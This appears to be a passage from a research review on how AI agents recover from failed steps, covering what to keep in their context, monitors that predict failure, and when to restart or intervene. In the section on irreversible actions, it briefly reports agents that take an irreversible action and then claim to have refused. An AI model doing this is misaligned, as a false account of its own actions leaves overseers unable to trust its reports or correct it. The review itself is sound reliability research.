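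Showing one model only its most recent turns improved its accuracy in the running-sum task, but this works only when the agent can do without the older information. Asking models to check their earlier totals helped one family of models at first, but the checks then filled the context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

A correct reminder worked much better in a related task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B numbered a long series of records with reasoning switched off. When Serval added 10 to one of the numbers in the model's history, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When every later message began with the last correct number, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20. The reminder came from a program that had the right answer, and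 most scaffolds have no such program. Extra text can also do harm. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps without irrelevant text, but it lost count in all 20 runs when a block of such text came before every step.

### Recorded failures that changed nothing

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of an agent's context consisted of failed actions and their error messages. In ordinary ALFWorld runs, Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of tasks when that share was zero and 6.7% when it was at least 40%.

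Hard tasks cause more failed actions, and a stuck agent keeps adding failures until the run ends, so this 33-point gap does not measure the harm done by the record of failed actions. The same applies to the study's comparisons of other models, such as GPT-5.1, which completed 80.5% of ALFWorld tasks in runs without an error and 33.3% in runs with one.

To isolate the effect of the agent's history, Wang and colleagues paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and edited that history. The agent then continued from the same world state with the same number of steps left. In one version, they inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages, and in another, neutral turns of equal length. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with an unedited history.

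| Point in the run | Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| A quarter | 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| A quarter | 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −2.6 |
| Halfway | 1 | −4.3 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| Halfway | 2 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Halfway | 3 | −8.8 | −5.9 | −2.9 |

Failed actions lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. This difference did not clearly grow with the number of failures, but the loss from neutral text grew as more turns were inserted. With three inserted turns, neutral text alone accounted for about two thirds of the loss. When an agent has a long record of failures, the record's length may therefore reduce success more than its content does. Three repetitions at the earlier point gave almost the same results, but they all used the same tasks.

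The researchers also removed failures from histories that already contained them. Removing the latest one raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and removing the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The second result is hard to interpret because it comes from a different set of runs, all with at least two failures. Some of those agents may have been repeating an action, and deleting the repetition could have broken the loop. Deletion also shortens the context, which helps by itself.

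The inserted failures had not changed the state of the environment and probably contained little that would help with the task. Deletion should look most beneficial under these conditions. The experiment also tested only one small model in one environment.

### What makes a model repeat a failed call

*Feedback That Backfires* investigated which part of a recorded failure is harmful. It measured how likely six very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) were to repeat a failed tool call. When the models chose among four possible calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the call and its error message entered the context.

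The error message accounted for little of the increase. Most of the increase remained when the researchers replaced the message with a neutral acknowledgement, and they attribute 83% of the effect to the text of the call itself. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat the call did not help.

Having the scaffold delete the failed attempt did not help either. This restored the context that had produced the error, so agents repeated the exact call 2.6 times as often. In the same context, a model that always chooses its most likely action will make the same choice again, though choosing partly at random gives it a better chance of doing something else. Larger models may make better use of the error message.

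### A clean record when the error remains

In these experiments, the failures left nothing to repair. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that stay in the environment and need fixing. In the first experiment, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, and uses tools to find the right entry for each empty square. The researchers selected 319 unfinished runs in which the agent had made a wrong entry. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over for up to 24 steps with one of four versions of the run's record.

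| Version of the record | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, with the wrong entry and a message confirming it | 50.1% |
| Original, plus a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a truthful note identifying the wrong entry and giving the right one | 65.8% |
| Falsified, so that the agent seems to have made the right entry | 43.7% |

The grid contained the wrong entry in all four versions. Pakhomov and colleagues score recovery as the share of the next two or three unfinished squares that were correct at the end. These squares usually included the one with the error.

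The truthful note raised the score by 15.2 points over the note without information, while the falsified record lowered it by 6.4 points from the original. Both the truthful note and the falsified record showed the agent the right entry, so seeing the answer can't alone explain the difference. One likely reason is that an agent has no cause to revisit a square it seems to have filled in correctly.

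This explains only part of the loss, because 4.1 of the 6.4 points came from squares that the researchers had not edited in the record, and they have no explanation for that part. The two versions also differed in source as well as truth. The note arrived as a user's message, while the false entry appeared to be the agent's own action. Research on the self-correction blind spot showed that models often respond better to an error when it comes from a user.

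The truthful note was also unusually helpful because it contained the answer. Naming the correct square accounted for 11.6 points of the 15.2-point gain. In a separate test, a note that identified the wrong entry but didn't give the right one made no clear difference, with scores 1.6 points higher than with a neutral note (uncertainty range −1.0 to 4.4). A note that gave only the right entry raised scores by 11.7 points over the original record. A scaffold that detects an error often won't have the correction, so its notes would probably produce a gain smaller than 15 points.

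The researchers then corrected the grid itself in some runs. The falsified record lowered the score by 5.5 points when the error was still in the grid, but by only 1.6 points when the grid was correct, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between the two was in the expected direction, but it was small and statistically clear only for Claude Sonnet 5.

False impressions of this kind also arise without editing. Pakhomov and colleagues drew their starting points from 1,350 runs, and the agents declared the task finished in 1,074 of them. In 393 of those (37%), the grid contained a wrong entry that the environment had accepted with a success message.

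### The same message in two different worlds

The second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and gave stronger evidence that the state of the world matters. The researchers paused runs just after the agent's first successful change to the apps' database, such as creating a draft email. They either kept the change or reversed it, and put either the original success message or a failure message in the agent's record. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued 65 tasks twice in every combination, for a total of 1,040 runs.

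| Message in the record | Tasks completed when the change was missing | Tasks completed when the change was present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

Agents did about equally well whenever the message was true. When the change was missing, a false success message lowered completion by 16.9 points compared with a true failure message. When the change was present, a false failure message lowered it by 10.4 points compared with a true success message. The researchers later tested six more models. The pattern had the same direction in all eight models and met the study's strict standard for statistical significance in six.

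False failure messages led some agents to repeat changes that had already succeeded. In tasks where the change had added a new database record, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical copy in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. GPT-5.5 did so in 19% and 11% of runs, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The failure message said that no data had changed, so its wording may explain some of the duplicates.

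After a false success message, agents repeated the original request in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the change had really happened, so they did not rely on the messages alone. They had presumably looked at the apps and seen that something was missing.

Pakhomov and colleagues changed one message or added one note at a time. They did not test a complete program for summarising or cleaning up an agent's history, which might introduce many such changes or very few. Their results still give a clear reason not to record a step as done when it isn't.

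### Robots that remember their failed attempts

A failed attempt can contain a valuable lesson even when it leaves nothing in the world to repair. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 40 tasks for a simulated robot arm, each with a hidden obstacle that makes the obvious approach fail. In one task, a lock opens only when the robot turns the key counterclockwise. In another, a card is too thin to pick up from above, so the robot has to slide it to the edge of a board first.

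On 34 of the tasks, the researchers reset the scene after a failed attempt, left the obstacle in place and allowed up to three attempts in total. In one condition, the agent kept its full history, including its reasoning, the images it had seen and the result of each attempt. In the other, a fresh agent made each retry.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 45% of cases. Within three attempts, this rose to 62% with fresh agents that had no record of the failed attempts, and to 86% when the failed attempts stayed in the context. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 44%, 58% and 79%. Keeping the history also helped the weaker models, by 12.7 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 10.8 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On tasks with a single obstacle, agents solved 20% of cases only with the history and 1% only without it.

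Keeping the history therefore did little harm here, but the test design favours keeping it. Every task penalises an agent for repeating its first idea, which is not true of most ordinary work. The fresh agents also had no warning that the obvious approach would fail, although a warning would probably not have been enough. In a separate test, agents told only that an earlier attempt had failed tended to make the same wrong choice.

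Agents needed to know why they had failed. On the traps that agents most often failed to diagnose, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 93% of retries when it was told the hidden cause, compared with 43% without it. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 71% and 29%. In 51% of the attempts where GPT and Opus models missed the cause, they wrongly blamed imprecise movement and adjusted details such as speed or force.

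An agent may not need its whole history to benefit from a failure. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 75.0% of all tasks within three attempts when it kept its ordinary history. It completed 84.2%, with 28% fewer tokens, when it used RPent, a program that gives fresh sessions short factual notes about earlier attempts. RPent also makes the agent change a specific physical part of its approach on each retry, so the notes may not account for all of the improvement. The model completed 90.0% with LEAF-Lite, Xie and colleagues' own set of instructions, which combines a similar note and rule with extra checks during the task.

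### How far the results fit together

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears if one asks whether the failure's effects persist and whether the agent can learn something from the record that it can't easily learn elsewhere.

| | No useful lesson, or the lesson is recorded elsewhere | The failed attempt is the only source of the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing changed, or the change has been reversed** | Delete the attempt | Keep the attempt or an accurate note of the lesson |
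| **The change is still there** | Keep an accurate account of the change | Keep both the account and the lesson |

The failures in the ALFWorld experiment belong in the top left cell, so it makes sense that removing them helped. LEAF belongs in the top right because the reset removed the damage but not the obstacle. The grid and database experiments mostly concern the bottom row, where a false record can hide unfinished work.

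In Recovery-Bench, agents did best when given only the failed run's files, without its history. This result is harder to interpret because the files still contained the effects of the failure. The agents could inspect the files themselves, and the history may have been a poor guide because it came from a much weaker model. This explanation is reasonable, but I came up with it after seeing the result.

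Differences between models may also explain some of the disagreement. The experiments in which the record by itself did harm used small models or models with reasoning switched off. LEAF used mostly large models at high reasoning effort, and Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning removed self-conditioning in their task. Strong reasoning models may be better at learning from a failure without imitating it. Testing this would require varying the model, the lesson and the world state on the same tasks, which none of these studies did.

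### Choosing what to do with a failed attempt

Keeping the record is a sensible default while the context has room, especially for the most recent failure. It takes little extra processing and cannot introduce a false statement. *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2* (2025), Philipp Schmid's follow-up to Ji's essay, recommends keeping the full record first and summarizing only as a last resort. It also recommends sharing the full history with another agent that needs it, such as a debugging agent that has to see earlier attempts.

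Deletion suits failures that changed nothing and are no longer informative, such as a malformed call that the agent has since corrected. Deleting a failure before the agent has found a working call can return it to the context that caused the failure, so it is better to wait. Waiting also lets the scaffold remove several failures at once and reprocess the context only once. A timed-out request should stay in the record until the agent or the scaffold has confirmed whether it took effect.

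In a long run, the agent eventually has to shorten the record it works from. The safest cuts are those it can reverse. Manus, for example, drops the text of a web page but keeps its address, and Schmid recommends replacing a long file with its path. When Manus has to summarise, it leaves the most recent tool calls in full.

An agent's own summary of a failed attempt may preserve the mistake that caused the failure. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested agents on a visual puzzle about unscrewing bolts and asked them to write an account of each failure before retrying. In all 24 accounts, the agents blamed the execution of the plan or a lack of information about its results. They proposed continuing with the failed plan in 15 of the accounts and never proposed a different one.

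Summaries also don't always save money. In the study of Python bugs described earlier, Ye and colleagues found that a lesson written by the model was no better than a shortened transcript of the failed attempt. The success rate with the lesson was 1.7 points lower (uncertainty range −8.7 to 4.9). The lesson added $0.009 to a retry that otherwise cost about $0.021, while the transcript added $0.004. Attempts in the study lasted at most eight responses, so a summary would compare better on longer runs.

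An annotation can correct a misleading record without hiding what happened. It works best when it contains the missing fact, such as the right entry in the grid or the last correct number in the count. A bare remark that something went wrong is less useful. A scaffold rarely has the right answer, but it can often check the current state by listing the changed files or querying the database. The message type may also matter, since some models respond better to an error in a new user message than in a tool message.

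Starting over with a fresh context removes misleading history along with everything useful. It makes the most sense when the scaffold can also reset the environment, but even then the new agent should normally get a short factual note on what the earlier agent tried and what happened. As after a rollback, the note must also list any effects that remain. It should keep these facts separate from the earlier agent's theory about the cause, which may be wrong.

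No choice about what to keep from a failed attempt will rescue every run. Ye and colleagues retried each of 181 failures five times, giving the agent different information about the first attempt each time, and in one retry none at all. All five retries failed in 63 cases and all five succeeded in 17. The information could have affected the outcome only in the other 101, where results varied between retries, and some of that variation was due to luck.

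Pakhomov and colleagues recommend testing a method for editing histories before using it. An evaluator can save the world state and context at a failure, then let the agent continue several times from each version of the history. One version should contain neutral text of the same length as any added note. A single continuation per version is too few. When *LongPuzzleBench* repeated 15 of its retries under the same conditions, 8 ended differently.

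## Deciding whether to continue, restart or step in

Someone supervising an agent has to decide what to do before they know how the run will end. They can let the agent continue, stop it and start over, or step in, for example by pointing out an error, undoing the last action or taking over the task.

### Comparing the options

Continuing is the right choice if it has a better chance of success than a fresh start with the remaining budget, after allowing for other costs. In symbols, continue if

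V(hₜ) − w > F(B − t) − c

V(hₜ) is the prefix value at step t, and F(B − t) is the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds in the remaining steps. w is the expected harm from waiting, and c is the loss from the interruption, both as a share of the value of a completed task.

Suppose an agent has used 40 of its 100 steps and has a 35% chance of success if it continues. A fresh attempt would succeed 60% of the time with 100 steps, but only 45% of the time with the remaining 60. Restarting is therefore better by 10 percentage points. If the interruption also does harm equal to 15% of the task's value, perhaps because someone has to rebuild the environment, continuing is better (0.35 against 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30). The same comparison applies to stepping in, with the chance of success after the intervention in place of F(B − t), the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds in the remaining steps.

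Shen and colleagues found that restarts helped when they had measured the prefix value. A live system has to estimate that value, usually with a monitor that reads the run so far and predicts whether it will fail.

### Why irreversible actions change the answer

Waiting to step in does little harm while an agent is reading files or editing a copy, but it can do a lot of harm if the next action is a payment. *Revisable by Design* argues that once an agent has taken an action with no exact inverse, no better plan, prompt or model can avoid the burden of compensating for it. Developers can reduce that burden only by changing the tools or postponing the irreversible steps. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can also limit which corrections are possible later. Restarting does not help, because the action's effects are still in place when the new attempt begins.

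The time to step in is before an irreversible action, even if the run is probably going well. If a €1,000 payment has a 5% chance of going to the wrong supplier and being lost, the expected loss is €50, so a check that costs €5 is worthwhile. Relying on the agent to pause by itself is risky. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

### When stepping in does harm

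An intervention can derail a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the trade-off with three numbers: the failure rate without intervention (p), the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues (r), and the share of successful runs that it disrupts (d). The success rate changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d

so stepping in helps only if p > d/(r + d).

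Researchers tested a small critic model that either undid the agent's last action or added a warning that the agent was likely to fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it rated a failing case as riskier than a successful one 94% of the time (0.5 is guessing). But on a question-answering benchmark, the best version of the intervention lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5%. GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and about 4 percentage points on the same questions, so the harm depended heavily on how well the agent handled interruptions.

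In a pilot on 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time. The intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs and disrupted about 56% of successful ones, so it should help only when the failure rate is above 0.56/0.68, or 82%. At the pilot's failure rate, the predicted gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, success did improve, from 5.8% to 8.6% with the best version. The 56% is a rough estimate because the pilot had only five or six successful runs to disrupt.

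### Predicting whether the agent will repair an error

Many interventions would be unnecessary, since the agents in ReInBench repaired many errors by themselves. ReCoF, the predictor from Duan and colleagues, makes its forecast when an error occurs, using the task and up to five steps ending with the error. Several small classifiers, trained on earlier errors and their outcomes, score the text and screenshots. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, makes a separate prediction. A formula then combines the classifiers' scores with this prediction, which also affects how much weight each classifier gets.

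The test set for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 120 errors. The agent never repaired 53 of them and repaired the other 67. The published percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

| Predictor | Unrepaired errors caught | Unrepaired errors missed | Repaired errors interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight, adapted to this task | 18 | 35 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash alone | 30 | 23 | 13 |
| ReCoF | 40 | 13 | 17 or 18 |

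ReCoF catches about ten more unrepaired errors than the language model alone, but makes four or five more needless interruptions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the intervention works. If it fixed 30% of the errors that needed help and spoiled 20% of the repairs it interrupted, using ReCoF would result in about 8 more repaired errors, compared with only 2 or 3 more from stepping in after every error.

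Those rates are invented, because Duan and colleagues carried out no interventions, so ReCoF's gain over waiting is unknown. They also told the predictor which step contained the error. A live system would have to find that step itself and would sometimes flag a correct one. ReCoF caught a smaller share of unrepaired errors for the newer models, about 15 of 23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11 of 18 for Kimi K2.5.

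### Predicting whether the run will fail

Other monitors predict the outcome of the whole run. Their scores can overstate how well they do this, because some tasks are much harder than others. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two bugs in the web framework Django. An agent fixed the first bug in nine of ten attempts and the second in one of ten. A predictor that ignores the run and gives each attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance, so it can't help decide which attempt to stop.

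In simulations with a fixed token budget, early stopping helped only when the monitor's AUROC *within* a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues found much the same in 147,002 recorded coding runs (*Continue or Restart?*, 2026). At 20,000 tokens into a run, none of their predictors could tell successful from failed attempts at the same task. On the largest set of runs, the AUROC rose to 0.56 at 60,000 tokens, but by then only 23% of runs were still going.

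They then used the recordings to simulate restarts. If a run stops at 20,000 tokens under a shared limit of 75,000, its replacement has 55,000 left. A replacement that needs 60,000 counts as a failure, even though it would have succeeded as the first run. Restarting the lowest-scoring half of active runs reduced the success rate by 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model and scaffold. In the worst case, the success rate fell from 28.7% to 20.7%, while average use rose from 68,100 to 69,900 tokens.

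Continuing was better than restarting in 216 of 224 settings and tied in seven. Half of these settings had limits of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, which left a replacement run little chance of finishing. The results at the two larger limits are more informative, and there continuing was better in 111 of 112 settings. These results apply to restarts from scratch triggered by fairly simple monitors, and all the replacement runs came from old recordings.

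### Restarting with the earlier edits

A new attempt can save some of the lost work if it can reuse the old code. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor with 0.6 billion parameters to read the task and the last eight steps of a coding run. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system lets the agent finish its current edit, then restarts the same model with an empty context and a new budget. The restarted agent can inspect the old edits and apply or discard them, and its instructions describe them as unverified.

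Without the monitor, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 333 of 500 runs (66.6%) on SWE-bench Verified. When set to allow false alarms in up to about 25% of successful runs, the monitor stopped 194 runs. The reported percentages imply that 114 of these would have failed and 80 would have succeeded.

| Result of restarting | With the old edits | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs rescued, of 114 | 33 | 23 |
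| Successful runs lost, of 80 | 7 | 22 |
| Change in success rate | +5.2 points | +0.2 points |
| Extra tokens | 43.8% | 18.2% |

The old edits helped mainly by limiting the damage from false alarms. Waiting for the current edit before stopping a run also helped, reducing the share of falsely stopped runs that were lost from 18.8% to 8.8%. A stricter alarm setting gained 3.2 points but used 30.3% more tokens.

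A team that only wants to save money can stop runs without retrying them. At the strictest setting, this saved 20.4% of tokens, but it also stopped about 16 of the 333 successful runs, which would lower the success rate by about 3 points.

The 5.2-point gain is relative to an agent that got no extra tokens. The restart from scratch is only a partial control because it used fewer extra tokens. A stronger comparison would use the same number of extra tokens for longer runs or for randomly chosen second attempts.

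### Telemetry alarms and simple checks

Reading every step with a language model is expensive, so *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tests a monitor that uses only telemetry: a numerical representation of each step's text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details such as the tool used and the time taken. The monitor learns from healthy runs what the next step usually looks like and raises an alarm when departures from that pattern accumulate. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

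On real runs of simple tool-using tasks, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 11 of 63 successful runs (17%). The abstract's better figure, 71% of failures at a 5% false-alarm budget, comes from simulated telemetry. The monitor also needs new training data for each deployment. When Dubey moved it to another model without recalibration, it did no better than chance and raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs.

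Simple rules did better on the same runs. One recomputed the agent's stated total from the tool results, and another checked that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures on these runs and 93% on a later set of 120, with no false alarms in either. These tasks suit such rules unusually well because a program can calculate the correct total.

Dubey then returned each flagged run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts. A plain retry from there rescued 16% of the failures. Telling the agent which check had failed rescued 45% and raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73%. This added about one model call per run. Telling the agent exactly what the check had found, often including the right total, worked no better than naming the check.

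The rules triggered these repairs, not the telemetry alarm, so it is unclear how much the alarm itself improves on waiting. In a small test where telemetry alarms did trigger retries, the retries fixed only one of five kinds of planted fault, a sudden change of goal. When a tool was broken, retrying produced the same bad result.

### Switching method when progress stalls

An agent that keeps trying variations of one bad idea may need a new plan more than a restart. In *ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2025), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, a model scores each step's progress from 0 to 10. Every three steps, the system makes small revisions to the agent's instructions. If five scores in a row are below 4, it generates a diagnosis and a short plan, then doesn't intervene for five steps while the agent carries out the plan. In one run, the agent kept trying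 to heat a tomato on a stove. The diagnosis was that this environment requires a microwave, and the agent then finished the task.

| Success on 134 ALFWorld tasks | GPT-5 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 46.3% | 35.1% |
| Diagnosis only | 53.0% | 42.5% |
| Regular revisions only | 69.4% | 61.2% |
| Both | 88.1% | 75.4% |

Adding the diagnosis to regular revisions improved results by 18.7 points for GPT-5 and 14.2 for Qwen3-8B, so less than half of the total improvement came from the switch. With GPT-5, the full system needed about 60 extra model calls per task. Another method, ReflAct, reached 80.6% with Qwen3-8B using one worked example and about a tenth as many calls as the full system, so where a good example is available, using it may be a remedy that takes less computation.

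Kadu and Krishnan report no false triggers with GPT-5. The scoring model overrated about 3% of steps, which would delay a switch rather than cause a needless one. To show that the timing of the diagnosis matters, a test would have to compare triggered diagnosis with the same diagnosis at fixed intervals.

*Sentry* (2026) combines this approach with faster corrections. It has the agent fix an invalid action at once, gives guidance when a run stalls, and checks later whether the guidance helped. Sentry adds nothing to the context while the agent is making progress.

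### A procedure for a live run

1. Before deploying any intervention, run about 50 tasks with and without it, and use it only if p > d/(r + d). Vasudev and colleagues tested this rule, though 50 tasks give rough estimates.
2. Hold every irreversible action until a program or a person has checked its details. This is an inference from the costs, not a tested rule.
3. Check results with simple rules wherever possible. When a check fails, return to the last sound step and name the check. Dubey tested this on short tasks with small models.
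4. If an error does no harm while it stands, give the agent two or three steps to repair it. This is an inference from how quickly agents usually recover.
5. If about five steps pass without progress, ask for a diagnosis and a new plan. This is tested, but mainly in one simulated household.
6. If only a person can remove the obstacle, such as a missing permission, stop and ask. Chen and colleagues' tests on deliberately blocked tasks support giving agents a way to do this.
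7. Do not restart from scratch because of an early warning alone. This is tested on recorded coding runs.
8. If a coding run still looks likely to fail later on, restart it with an empty context and offer the earlier edits. This is tested. As after a rollback, also list the old attempt's outside effects, which is an inference.
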